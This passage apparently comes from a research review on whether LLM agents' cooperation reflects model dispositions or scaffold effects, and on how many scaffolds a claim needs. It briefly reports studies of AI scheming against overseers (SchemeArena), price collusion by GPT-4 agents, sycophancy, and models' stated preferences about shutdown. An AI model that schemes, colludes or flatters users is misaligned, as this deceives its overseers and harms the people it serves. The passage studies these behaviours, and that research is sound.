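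A second simulation compared the effects of persona layout and the environment, and which was larger depended on the model. A hundred copies of a model, each with a fixed opinion on AI regulation, spent 15 rounds posting, replying and reposting on a simulated social network. The researchers measured assortativity, a number from −1 to 1 for how much the agents interacted with others who shared their opinion. For GPT-5.2, rewriting bulleted personas as prose lowered assortativity by 0.194, while making agents active more often changed it by 0.068. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the same two interventions changed it by 0.002 and 0.103.

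GPT-5.2 chose the same type of action in 99.7% of paired decisions under the two layouts, but the same target in only 55.1%. The second figure overstates the change because it counts pairs in which neither decision had a target as mismatches. It also has no baseline from running the same layout twice, which would show how often the target changes by chance.

Even the settings that mattered differed between the two papers. In the earlier paper, GPT-5.2's assortativity depended on the number of posts each agent saw but not on how often agents were active. The later paper found the reverse.

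### Twenty-five scaffolds around one model

The Concordia contest took the opposite approach, with one fixed model and many scaffolds. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* that 25 teams submitted agents. Each team wrote only the scaffold. The organisers ran every entry on Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion weights, so differences between the entries can't come from the weights.

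The agents acted in five kinds of text-based story. They haggled over the price of fruit, decided whether to join a strike, agreed on a pub with friends, negotiated an alliance between villages, or played games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma on a reality show. In "resident" scenarios, most characters ran the team's scaffold and a few were background players. In "visitor" scenarios, the team's agent was in the minority and had to adapt to the others. The teams practised on public scenarios, and the organisers then evaluated the agents on 14 scenarios the teams had not seen.

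Raw scores from a fruit market and a strike are not comparable, so the organisers rescaled each one:

normalised score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible).

If a scenario allowed scores from 10 to 60, for example, a score of 35 would become 0.5. The average across agents was 0.426. This measures how much the agents achieved where the organisers had made mutual gains possible. Like the coordination score in Tessera and colleagues' survival game, it is not a cooperation rate. For the contest ranking, the organisers used Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players from the results of individual games.

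Smith and colleagues also compared each entry with a reference scaffold called the "rational agent", using a statistical model that allowed for differences in scenario difficulty. Five entries clearly beat it, while most did about as well or significantly worse. In 25 comparisons at the 95% level, chance alone would produce fewer than one clear winner on average, so scaffolds probably did improve the results of the same weights.

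The published average has a standard error of 0.005. If the organisers calculated it across the 25 agents, the agents' averages had a standard deviation of only about 0.025, or 2.5 points on a 100-point scale. The task seems to have mattered much more. Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the abilities they expected it to require. Persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 points when a scenario was labelled as requiring them. Average scores were low in most scenarios but approached 90% of the maximum in one.

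Contest entries are a selected sample of scaffolds, so we can learn only a limited amount from their spread. Every team was trying to score well at cooperation and could discard designs that failed in practice, so the entries probably differed less than scaffolds that developers build for unrelated purposes. Selection can also distort the ranking. Several participants reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios than in the final evaluation, which suggests they had tuned their scaffolds to the practice set. A different set of unseen scenarios might have favoured other entries.

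The contest also can't detect a model-by-scaffold interaction, because it used only one model, Gemma 2. That model was small even by 2024 standards and sometimes failed to produce a meaningful reply. According to Smith and colleagues, persuasion was the main ability that distinguished the best entries from the rational agent, and common failures included losing track of the task. Some of the winning scaffolds may have succeeded by making up for these weaknesses. A stronger model might gain little from the same help, which could change the ranking of the scaffolds.

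### How a share of 0.5% can hide a 36-point gap

Gringras's safety tests varied model, scaffold and task together. They produced 60,112 answers, each scored as safe or unsafe. The questions came from four benchmarks (standard test sets) covering social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and the refusal of harmful or harmless requests.

This design lets us estimate how much of the variance in the answers comes from each source. The choice of benchmark explained 15.1%, the choice of model 1.5% and the choice of scaffold 0.5%. Interactions between two of these factors explained another 3.9%, and 77.6% remained unexplained, mostly because answers differed from question to question within the same condition.

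The map-reduce scaffold, which splits up each question, lowered safety considerably, even though the choice of scaffold explains only 0.5% of the variance. Overall, 75.9% of answers were safe with direct prompting, 75.1% with the simple-tools scaffold, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. The fall of 7.3 points from direct prompting to map-reduce means one more unsafe answer in every 14. But the variance of the four averages is only about 0.0009, while the total variance of a yes-or-no outcome with an average of *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), or about 0.19 here. Dividing the first number by the second gives roughly 0.4%, close to the published figure, which also adjusts for the other factors.

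The averages also conceal opposite changes in different models. The reversal between Opus and GPT-5.2 on the sycophancy questions was part of a wider split under map-reduce, as the shares of non-sycophantic answers show:

| | Direct | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
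| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

The changes for Llama and Opus are 35.6 points apart, but they almost cancel in the average and barely show up in the shares of variance. The model-scaffold interaction term, also 0.5%, averages over all four benchmarks, so it leaves out much of any effect confined to one of them. A shift of 18 points in one combination of model, scaffold and benchmark affects only about 500 of the 60,112 answers, so it adds little more than 0.1% to the variance. A developer who uses Opus with map-reduce would still see the whole effect.

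Gringras looked for an explanation in the sub-questions that the models wrote when they split up a task. These sometimes repeated the user's politics, values or opinions. Opus included such details for about half of the questions, and was non-sycophantic in 18.7% of those cases, compared with 46.0% of the others. Llama included them for only about a quarter. In a scaffold like this, each model writes part of its own prompt, so two models that start with the same question can end up answering different ones. Repeating these details can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek did it most often and its score fell by only 4.2 points. The questions for which a model repeated them may also have been harder.

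The benchmark's large share needs the same caution, because it depends on which tests are included. With direct prompting, models gave safe answers to 90.8% of the bias questions but only 33.8% of the sycophancy questions, and "safe" means something different in each test. A rough calculation from the direct-prompting averages attributes 21% of the variance to the benchmark with all four tests, and about 3% without the sycophancy questions. The scaffold's share likewise depends on which scaffolds a researcher includes. Two of the three in this study made little difference on average, and replacing them with designs like map-reduce could have raised the share considerably. These percentages describe these tests and scaffolds, and there is no reason to expect the same percentages elsewhere.

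None of the four benchmarks is a strategic task, where another player's responses could magnify a change in the model's behaviour. The 0.5% is therefore a poor guide to how much a scaffold would change cooperation.

### The same structure with different instructions

In a separate experiment, Gringras kept the scaffold's structure fixed and changed only its instructions. All three versions made four calls to the model, but they asked it to check for bias with increasing insistence. The mildest version changed accuracy on the bias questions by less than 4 points in all six models. The most insistent version lowered it by between 2.3 points (Opus) and 22.0 points (Mistral). Many of the new errors came from excessive caution, as models answered that the text didn't settle a question when it did. The extra calls had little effect by themselves, but their wording had a large effect in some models.

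Question format also mattered. Gringras gave five models 70 of the sycophancy questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. GPT-5.2 scored highest on multiple choice, at 57.1% to Opus's 42.1%, but Opus led on the open-ended form, at 75.0% to 60.0%. Part of this reversal could come from the scoring, because a program read the multiple-choice answers while another language model judged the open-ended ones.

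Small changes in instructions also affect agents in a more clearly strategic setting. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The scaffold showed the model past prices and profits, along with notes it had written to itself. Two versions of the prompt asked for the highest long-run profit, but one also mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Agents given that reminder charged less, but prices rose above the competitive level with both prompts, as they would if the firms were colluding. The reminder gave the agents a relevant fact as well as a hint, so either could explain the difference.

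Researchers have begun to use similar designs to study scheming, in which an AI agent pursues a hidden goal while deceiving the people who oversee it. *SchemeArena* (2026) varies separate features of each scenario and tests five models, including Qwen3-8B, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It distinguishes the propensity to scheme without encouragement from the ability to carry out a scheme when given guidance. GPT-4o simulates the results of all tool calls. This keeps the simulator constant across conditions, but it adds to the environment another language model whose replies depend on each agent's tool calls.

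### Comparing the sizes

These studies don't support a single ranking of scaffold, wording, task and model. The task mattered more than the scaffold on average in both the contest and Gringras's tests, but the layout of a persona changed some models' cooperation by more than most of the other differences here. The table gives each result in its study's own units, because a percentage of variance can't be converted into points of cooperation. For Ye and colleagues, the ranges run from the least to the most affected model, and each model's effect is the largest difference between any two versions of the text.

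| Study | Design | Quantity varied | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma in self-play, four models | Layout of the persona | 7.7 to 77.7 points of cooperation |
| | | Wording of the game | 3.3 to 19.3 points |
| | | Display of the history | 1.0 to 13.8 points |
| Smith and colleagues | Text-based social scenarios, one model | Scaffold (25 entries) | Five entries clearly above the reference agent |
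| | | Abilities the scenario requires | 10 to 20 points lower for each of five abilities |
| Gringras | Safety questions, six models, direct prompting and three scaffolds | Scaffold | 0.5% of variance; −16.8 to +18.8 points on sycophancy under map-reduce |
| | | Model | 1.5% of variance |
| | | Benchmark | 15.1% of variance |
| | Bias questions, six models, four calls each | Insistence of the instructions | 2.3 to 22.0 points lower than direct prompting |
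| Fish and colleagues | Simulated market, GPT-4 | Reminder about undercutting | Lower prices, but still above the competitive level |

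## What about a model stays the same across scaffolds?

Scaffolds can change a model's cooperation rate by tens of percentage points, but the weights affect it too. History length made little difference in ten of the 28 model-game pairings that Liu and colleagues tested. Fine-tuning Mistral, which changed only the weights, raised its cooperation with both short and long histories. These results don't settle whether the weights give a model some property that researchers could measure in one scaffold and expect to find in another, or whether that property would count as a strategic disposition.

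### Recognising a model by how it works

Some of the best evidence for stable differences between models comes from coding agents. Customers usually can't inspect the model they pay for, so a provider could secretly substitute another one. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, tried to detect such substitutions from the agent's behaviour. They gave 24 models three small programming tasks, each in two versions. One task shows whether the agent tests its own bug fix, another how it reacts to a temporary test failure, and the third what it does when an old test contradicts the instructions. The six runs give a profile of 272 measurements, which a classifier compares with 15 earlier profiles of each model.

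The classifier named the right model 91.4% of the time in OpenCode, 98.9% in OpenHands and 96.3% in mini-swe-agent, all coding scaffolds. Guessing would succeed 4.2% of the time. In a harder test that included runs from models outside the reference set, the classifier correctly identified 71 to 76% of the runs by known models and wrongly accepted 12 to 15% of the others as known.

Wang and colleagues built a separate reference set for each scaffold they tested, so their results show that models can be distinguished within a scaffold. They don't show that a profile recorded in OpenCode would identify the same model in OpenHands. Ten groups of measurements, including the choice of commands and the step from editing to testing, were highly informative in both scaffolds. But a model might test its work more than others do in one scaffold and less in the other, and testing would help to identify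 it in both.

In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) used classifiers to identify which of 15 models was behind an automated cyberattack. They were right about 90% of the time on scaffolds or types of task missing from the training data, but their method also used the names that the models gave for themselves.

Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Agent Behavior Maps*. They combined 12 models with 12 scaffolds, which differed in how they displayed the history, whether they had the model rewrite a plan, and whether they had it reason before acting. For each of the 144 systems, they calculated the probability of every action in 359 recorded agent runs, then placed systems with similar probabilities close together on a map. The map's main direction of difference separated the models, and systems with the same model shared much of their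 position.

Adding a part to the scaffold shifted a model's position, and the shifts from two parts roughly added up. The shift predicted by this addition and the actual shift had a median cosine similarity of 0.90, where 1 means the same direction. The agreement was weaker in simulated household tasks (0.63) and software repair (0.81). Scaffold effects can therefore be fairly predictable within one model. However, Fujikawa and colleagues did not analyse whether the same part shifts different models in the same direction, so the size of any model-by-scaffold interaction is unknown. All 12 scaffolds were also variations on a single design.

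An agent can have a recognisable style that does not come from the model's weights. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) reports that a classifier could identify agents from records of their actions almost 90% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. It also reports that developers can program such a style. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026), an analysis of 143,209 runs, finds that the model, the scaffold and the effort setting all affect how an agent works.

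Even if a model's recognisable style comes from its weights, it may reveal little about how the model treats others. The task with the contradictory test comes closest to measuring a disposition among Wang and colleagues' tasks, because the agent has to decide which requirement to follow. Leaving it out reduced accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, more than leaving out either of the others. But none of the tasks involved another player with its own interests.

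### Predicting behaviour from games

In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel studied more than 200,000 strategic decisions by seven models. They used a model's behaviour in five to ten game scenarios to forecast its choices in others. The forecasts accounted for about half of the variance in the new scenarios, with an average *R*² of 0.51.

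Some of that success may come from the games rather than the models. If every model defects more when the temptation is greater, a forecast can be fairly accurate without capturing anything specific to one model. A useful baseline would be the average choice of the other models in the same scenario. Za and colleagues also describe forecasts across scenarios, not across scaffolds. This seems to matter, since they found that the same instruction to be "rational" changed behaviour in opposite directions in different model families. A forecast made without that instruction could fail in a scaffold that includes it.

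Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, changed both the scaffold and the outcome they measured. They had 41 open-weight models play six group games through a plain prompt. They then put copies of each model into teams that analysed data and wrote a scientific report, with programming tools, messages between teams and a shared budget. A language model scored the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness, none of which is a cooperation rate.

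How models played the games predicted their scores even after the researchers controlled for model size and benchmark results, but the direction of the relationship often varied. In the weakest-link game, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort any player makes. Models that made more effort in this game wrote reports that were more accurate but less complete and of lower quality.

The most consistent predictor came from a game in which each player takes units from a shared pool and puts them into its team's work. Players pay for each unit, and a team produces nothing if any member takes none. Everyone does best when each player takes six of a possible ten units. Models that took more did worse on all three scores. In their conclusion, Kumar and colleagues describe these models as withdrawing from joint work, but in this game taking units is how a player contributes. Wastefulness may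 be a better explanation, since a wasteful model would also use up its team's shared budget.

The uncertainty is probably larger than the paper reports. The statistical model estimates the effects of 11 characteristics from only 41 language models. It also treats 3,473 combinations of language model and condition as separate observations, without a term for other lasting differences between language models.

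Some profiles may also have little to do with cooperation. Small models such as Qwen3-4B chose numbers close to the maximum of 10 in several games. The maximum is the most cooperative choice in the weakest-link game but the most selfish in a game about sharing a common resource. A model that tends to pick high numbers would have a stable and recognisable profile without any consistent attitude towards the other players.

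### When response habits look like a personality

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, found the same problem in personality tests. These tests often include opposing statements, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". An anxious person should agree with the first and disagree with the second, but a respondent who tends to agree with everything will agree with both.

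Suppose a respondent has a trait level θ and a response bias *b*, and the middle of the answer scale is *m*. The expected average answers are

direct statements: θ + *b*  
reversed statements: 2*m* − θ + *b*.

Differences in the trait move the two averages in opposite directions, while differences in bias move them in the same direction. If ρ is the correlation between the two averages across respondents, the share of the differences due to bias is (1 + ρ)/2.

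Correlations between direct and reversed items for five personality traits ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 among almost 21,000 people, but from +0.61 to +0.81 among 56 language models. Bias therefore accounted for 9 to 16% of the differences between people and 81 to 90% of those between models. Tests of risk-taking, including tasks with actual choices between gambles, had the same problem. When a test contained equal numbers of direct and reversed items, the models' apparent consistency fell to about zero. Commercial models had less bias than open-weight ones, but more than the average person.

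These biases were stable within each model, especially across tests of the same type. Repeatable differences between models are not enough to establish a disposition, since a preference for high numbers or option B is also repeatable. In a game, researchers can check for such biases by changing the label and position of the cooperative move, as Akata and colleagues did.

Meyer and colleagues did not test strategic games, and many of their items, such as one about enjoying parties, make little sense for a language model. They warn against concluding that models have no dispositions, because tests designed for models might still find some.

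Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, tested whether an assigned persona affects a model's answers. They gave five personas to 13 small models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They also wrote five equivalent versions of each of four parts of the prompt: the persona's wording, the instructions, the question and the answer symbols. This made 625 prompts for every question and persona. For a substantial share of the questions, switching between these versions explained more of the variation than the choice of persona did. This was still true of some questions in the largest models.

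This tests how well a prompt controls a model, so it can't show that the weights have no tendency of their own. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that the personas may also have contained too little information about the traits in the questionnaire. Still, the result casts doubt on studies that assign a small model a character and treat its answers as that character's behaviour.

### The person-situation debate

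Psychologists have had a similar argument about people. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel pointed out that behaviour in one situation is usually a poor guide to behaviour in another, with correlations that rarely exceed about 0.30. Seymour Epstein and others replied that a single observation is unreliable and that averages over many occasions are much more consistent. If any two situations correlate at 0.30, the averages from two separate sets of ten situations should correlate at about 0.81. A person can therefore have a stable general tendency that predicts little about what they do on a particular occasion.

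Mischel and Yuichi Shoda later argued that the way a person's behavior varies between situations is part of their personality. In a study with Jack Wright, they examined how children at a summer camp behaved in different situations, such as when another child teased them or an adult warned them. Two children with the same overall level of aggression could have different "if-then" profiles, with one aggressive mainly when teased and the other mainly when warned. These profiles tended to recur over the summer.

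A model in different scaffolds is only partly like a person in different situations. People bring their memories and habits of reasoning into each new situation, but a scaffold determines much of what a model remembers and whether it reasons before acting. Changing the scaffold can therefore be like changing part of the person as well as the situation.

### Three positions on the model's disposition

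The debate suggests two ways a model could have a strategic disposition despite large scaffold effects. A sceptic can reject both and attribute the behaviour only to the system.

| Position | What to expect in new scaffolds | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model has a general tendency | Its average over many scaffolds stays high or low compared with other models | Averages over two separate samples of scaffolds rank the models differently |
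| The model has a conditional profile | It follows a stated pattern, such as cooperating after a short history and defecting after a long one | The pattern doesn't recur, or every scaffold needs its own condition |
| Only the system has a disposition | Results from the same model in other scaffolds don't improve predictions | Those results do improve predictions for scaffolds that nobody has tried |

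An average can hide important differences. In Liu and colleagues' trust game, Gemma-3-12B cooperated in 23% of decisions and Llama-4-Scout in 27%, averaged over history lengths of one, two, ten and 80 rounds. But with one round of history, Gemma cooperated 0.1% of the time and Llama 38.7%. A buyer who planned to use a one-round history would learn very little from the averages. Results for each history length also need repeated measurement. At ten rounds, Gemma cooperated about ten points more often than Llama, but a gap of that size could be chance.

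Much of the evidence from games fits a conditional profile. In Affonso's study, Claude Opus 4.6 usually cooperated after cooperation and rarely after defection. Za and colleagues found that models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy of themselves if the stranger's choices were equally likely to match their own. Both conditions are general enough to apply to a new scaffold. By contrast, "GPT-5.2 cooperates with a copy of itself when its persona is prose or a table, but not when it is a bulleted list" does not help predict what the model would do with a fourth layout. A profile made up only of conditions like this would be little more than a list of past results.

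The sceptical position allows that a system can behave consistently. The philosopher Jennifer McKitrick argues that some dispositions depend on an object's surroundings. A key has the power to open a certain door, but loses it if someone changes the lock, though the key itself hasn't changed. Cooperativeness could likewise belong to a model only in combination with a scaffold. A good reply to the sceptic would be a difference between models that persists in scaffolds that weren't used to find it. A difference within a single scaffold isn't enough, because two keys also behave differently in the same lock. Fujikawa and colleagues' map suggests that persistent differences exist in how models carry out tasks, but the game studies haven't tested enough models in enough scaffolds to show this for cooperation.

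Any such tendency would also be specific to one version of a model. In Affonso's games, the cooperation rate of OpenAI's models fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over four generations.

### A mask or an absent disposition?

Someone who believes a model is cooperative could explain its defection in a new scaffold by arguing that the scaffold hides its tendency to cooperate. Philosophers call something that hides a disposition a mask. In an example from Mark Johnston, a glass packed in protective material is still fragile, even though it won't break if dropped. Philosophers also say that an object can mimic a disposition it lacks. A steel pot with a bomb inside may shatter when it hits the floor, but it isn't fragile.

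Suppose a model cooperates in scaffold A and defects in scaffold B. B could be masking a cooperative disposition, or A could be mimicking one, for instance by including text that encourages cooperation. Switching between the two scaffolds can't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same results.

Researchers can make progress by restoring only what scaffold B removed. If B hides the other player's moves, they can add an accurate record of them, in several neutral wordings that don't recommend any action. If cooperation returns with every wording, B was probably preventing the model from acting on a tendency to reciprocate. If it returns only when the text calls the other player a "partner", the wording is probably producing the cooperation. Liu and colleagues' test doesn't meet this standard because the rounds of cooperation it added to the record were invented.

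Researchers can also keep scaffold B and gradually increase the benefit of cooperating. A model with a masked cooperative tendency should start to cooperate at a smaller benefit than a model without one, just as a packed glass should break when dropped from a lower height than a steel cup in the same packing. If the models reach 50% cooperation in the same order in several scaffolds, that is evidence of a tendency that was not visible in the original rates. The test works only if all the models understand the payoffs.

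Anyone who says that a scaffold masks a model's disposition should specify in advance which features of a scaffold would hide it. Otherwise they can explain away every defection, and no result could count against the claim that the model has the disposition.

The descriptions "cooperative, but masked by long histories" and "cooperates when the history is short" may predict exactly the same behaviour. The first implies that a short history reveals the model's real character. The same reasoning is easy to justify for a fragile glass protected by packing, because the packing is added to an ordinary object. A language model has no comparable state without a scaffold, since even the barest prompt determines its input and how it can answer. Unless researchers have an independent reason to treat one scaffold as normal, the second, conditional description is safer.

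## How many scaffolds must be sampled, and what must be reported, to support a claim about the model?

Researchers can test a difference between two models in a sample of scaffolds and estimate how far the result would hold in similar scaffolds. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for psychological and educational tests, is a method for doing this. Hardy and colleagues apply it to AI agents, and their formulas show when a study needs more scaffolds and when it needs more tasks.

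### Separating the model from the conditions

A researcher starts by deciding what to rank, known as the object of measurement. If the claim is about models, the scaffold and the task are conditions that could have been different. The researcher tests several models under various combinations of these conditions and divides the variation in their scores into variance components:

- V(M) is the variance between models' averages over all scaffolds and tasks.
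- V(MA) is the model-by-scaffold interaction, or how much the differences between models change from one scaffold to another.
- V(IM) is the corresponding interaction between model and task.
- V(res) is the remaining variation, including chance.

With *n*ᵢ tasks and *n*ₐ scaffolds, the generalizability coefficient for ranking models is

V(M) / [V(M) + V(IM)/*n*ᵢ + V(MA)/*n*ₐ + V(res)/(*n*ᵢ*n*ₐ)].

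Adding tasks shrinks only the terms divided by *n*ᵢ, so it can't reduce the error from having tested too few scaffolds. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose researchers measure cooperation as a proportion from 0 to 1 and find V(M) = 0.020, V(MA) = 0.030, V(IM) = 0.010 and V(res) = 0.040. With ten tasks and one scaffold, the coefficient is 0.020 / (0.020 + 0.001 + 0.030 + 0.004), or 0.36. Other designs give these results:

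| Tasks | Scaffolds | Runs per model | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.39 |
| Unlimited | 1 | Unlimited | 0.40 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 0.81 |

The square root of the coefficient is the expected correlation between a model's measured score and its average over all the conditions. It is 0.60 in the first design and 0.85 with ten tasks and five scaffolds.

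The formula leaves out V(A), the extent to which scaffolds raise or lower every model's score by the same amount, because such a change doesn't affect the ranking. But it does affect each model's cooperation rate, so a study can rank models reliably and still give a poor estimate of how often any of them cooperates. Hardy and colleagues found that scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark they analysed.

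Someone who wants to rank complete systems should count the scaffold's effects as signal. The coefficient for ranking systems is

[V(M) + V(A) + V(MA)] / [V(M) + V(A) + V(MA) + (V(IM) + V(IA) + V(res))/*n*ᵢ],

where V(IA) is the interaction between task and scaffold. If V(A) and V(IA) are both 0.010 in the example, ten tasks give a coefficient of 0.91. The same data can rank systems well and models badly.

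### Estimates from agent benchmarks

Hardy and colleagues' main dataset contains 29,923 attempts at tasks from nine benchmarks, by 54 models in 13 scaffolds. They count one network at two reasoning-effort settings as two models, so their V(M) includes some differences that could also count as scaffold effects. Across the benchmarks, the coefficient for ranking systems ranged from 0.935 to 0.994, but the coefficient for ranking models ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. The lowest value came from Online-Mind2Web, a test of web navigation, where even an unlimited number of tasks would raise the coefficient only to 0.153. Unlimited tasks would not raise the model coefficient by more than about 0.10 on any benchmark.

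Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks helped more, raising the projected coefficient from about 0.44 to 0.75. The pooled data also suggest that the best scaffold for a model depends on the type of task. The model-by-scaffold interaction had a standard deviation of 0.36 for the part shared across benchmarks and 0.55 for the part specific to each benchmark. Both estimates are uncertain, and both are in log-odds, the scale used to model success.

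Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, make the stronger claim that on long tasks, the scaffold often matters more than the choice among models of similar ability. On SWE-bench Pro, a coding test, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in one standard scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher in Anthropic's Claude Code than in that scaffold. But the models were closely matched and the two scaffolds were very different, so a more varied group of models could reverse the result. In Hardy and colleagues' pooled analysis, it was about equally likely that models varied more than scaffolds or the reverse.

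All these data record success or failure at tasks rather than strategic choices. Two other studies come closer to measuring dispositions. Gringras reports a coefficient of 0.251 (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.879) for a combined safety score based on four benchmarks and four scaffolds, counting direct prompting as one. The interval is so wide that the combined score could be worthless or very reliable. Gringras projects a coefficient of 0.51 with 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds. That would mean about a threefold reduction in error, matching the threefold increase in benchmarks, which suggests that the choice of benchmark caused most of the error.

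Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, measured eight models' stated preferences about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown and the loss of memory between conversations, using five prompt formats. In one format, the model chose between two outcomes. In another, the prompt made an outcome steadily worse until the model stopped accepting points in exchange for it. The main analysis covered five models, because the other three gave too many unusable answers. The five models' rankings of the outcomes had a coefficient of 0.348 across formats, and Hung estimates that about 38 formats would be needed to raise it to 0.80.

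Hung rescaled each model's scores within each format before comparing them, which removed any general tendency to accept or reject everything, so the result concerns a model's profile across outcomes. That general tendency could be more stable. The five formats may also measure partly different things, in which case some of the disagreement between them isn't error.

### How many scaffolds are enough?

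If *r* is the coefficient for one scaffold and there are enough tasks for task error to be negligible, the number of scaffolds needed to reach a target coefficient *t* is

*n*ₐ = *t*(1 − *r*) / [*r*(1 − *t*)].

A common target is 0.80, which makes the number 4(1 − *r*)/*r*. For a benchmark with many tasks, *r* is close to what Hardy and colleagues call inter-scaffold reliability, the expected agreement between two scaffolds. Their estimates and Hung's give the following rough answers:

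| | *r* | Needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing scientific results) | 0.852 | 1 scaffold |
| Online-Mind2Web | 0.151 | 23 scaffolds |
| Hung's preference profiles | About 0.10 | 38 prompt formats |

Even these numbers are more precise than the data justify. Hardy and colleagues had only two or three scaffolds per benchmark, and the 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577. The number of scaffolds needed could therefore be anything from three to almost 1,000.

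We can do a similar calculation for a strategic task, the trust game in *The Memory Curse*. If we treat its history lengths of 1, 2, 10 and 80 rounds as four scaffolds, the cooperation rates of the seven models give V(M) = 0.069, with 0.042 for the interaction and chance together. Sampling one history length gives a coefficient of 0.62, and sampling three would be enough to reach 0.80.

Much of that V(M) comes from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which cooperated at least 90% of the time at all four lengths. Without it, V(M) falls to 0.017, the coefficient for one length falls to 0.28, and the number needed rises from three to 11. The experiment's apparent reliability therefore depends heavily on one unusual model. With so few models, all four figures are rough, and they cover only one feature of a scaffold.

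A coefficient therefore depends on which models are compared as well as on the test. If the models all behave alike, V(M) is close to zero and no number of scaffolds will produce a reliable ranking. This would probably be true of the recent models in Tewolde and colleagues' one-round games, which nearly all defected, so a low coefficient there would not mean that their behaviour was unstable.

For comparing two particular models, the difference between them in each scaffold is more useful. With the invented variances above, and enough tasks to make other error negligible, this difference would have a standard deviation of about 24 points across scaffolds. If model A led model B by 20 points on average, researchers would need about nine scaffolds for a 95% confidence interval to exclude zero.

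A study also needs several scaffolds to estimate the interaction well. If the interaction effects are normally distributed, the 95% interval for their variance, including chance variation, runs from about 0.4 to 6 times the estimate with six models and two scaffolds, and from about 0.6 to 2.1 times with six models and five scaffolds.

### Can we simply add the model and the scaffold?

One scaffold would be enough to rank models if there were no interaction at all. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, make this assumption for coding agents. They give each model an ability θₘ, each scaffold an ability θₛ and each task a difficulty β, and set the probability of success to

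σ(θₘ + θₛ − β).

Because a scaffold adds the same θₛ for every model, it can't change their order.

To test this, they predicted results for model-scaffold pairings missing from the training data, though each model and scaffold appeared there in other pairings. They measured accuracy by how often a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure; guessing would score 0.5. The additive formula scored 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.923 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, two sets of programming tasks. Predictions based only on the difficulty of each task scored 0.852 and 0.839. A statistical model fitted to all the data, including the missing pairings, scored 0.949 and 0.935.

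The additive formula is useful for prediction, but this measure is a weak test for interactions. On other missing results from SWE-bench Verified, Ge and colleagues scored 0.939 by adding the two abilities and 0.937 by using only the larger one. A version that let some models respond more strongly to scaffolds than others also scored 0.939. Because such different formulas score almost the same, the measure could easily miss a moderate interaction. Ge and colleagues also warn that their assumption may fail as developers train more models together with specialised scaffolds.

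There is already good evidence against a purely additive account of cooperation. In the earlier paper by Ye and colleagues, changing the persona layout cut GPT-5.2's cooperation by 76 points in self-play but changed DeepSeek-V3.2's by only about 1 point.

### Testing every combination of components

A sample of complete scaffolds shows how much a ranking changes, but not which component changes it. A full factorial design can identify the component by testing every combination. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of a planning instruction, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection.

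For Llama-3.1-8B on a set of questions that required facts from several documents, adding up the separate effects of the five components explained 91.6% of the variance among the 32 scores. Including interactions between pairs of components worsened predictions for new combinations. Tools probably account for much of the 91.6%, since the average score was 0.204 with tools and 0.043 without them.

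The effect of a component could still depend on the model. Adding reflection to a scaffold with tools lowered the score of the 8B model by 0.072 and raised that of the 70B version by the same amount. Each comparison used a single run of 100 questions, so the exact sizes are uncertain. But they illustrate how components can combine almost additively within one model and still change the ranking of two models, which a factorial study of one model can't detect.

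Each additional component doubles the number of combinations, but testing half of them is often enough. With five components, 16 well-chosen combinations out of 32 let researchers estimate all five separate effects and all ten pairwise interactions, provided that interactions among three or more components are negligible. To support a claim about models, researchers must run the same combinations with more than one model. Zhang and colleagues suggest a minimum of two models and two scaffolds, which is enough to detect a reversal but not to estimate how common reversals are.

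### Adding games and opponents

A study of strategic behaviour has at least two more conditions, the game and the opponent. If G stands for games and O for opponents, a simplified coefficient for ranking models is

V(M) / [V(M) + V(MG)/*n*_G + V(MA)/*n*ₐ + V(MO)/*n*_O + V(res)/(*n*_G*n*ₐ*n*_O)],

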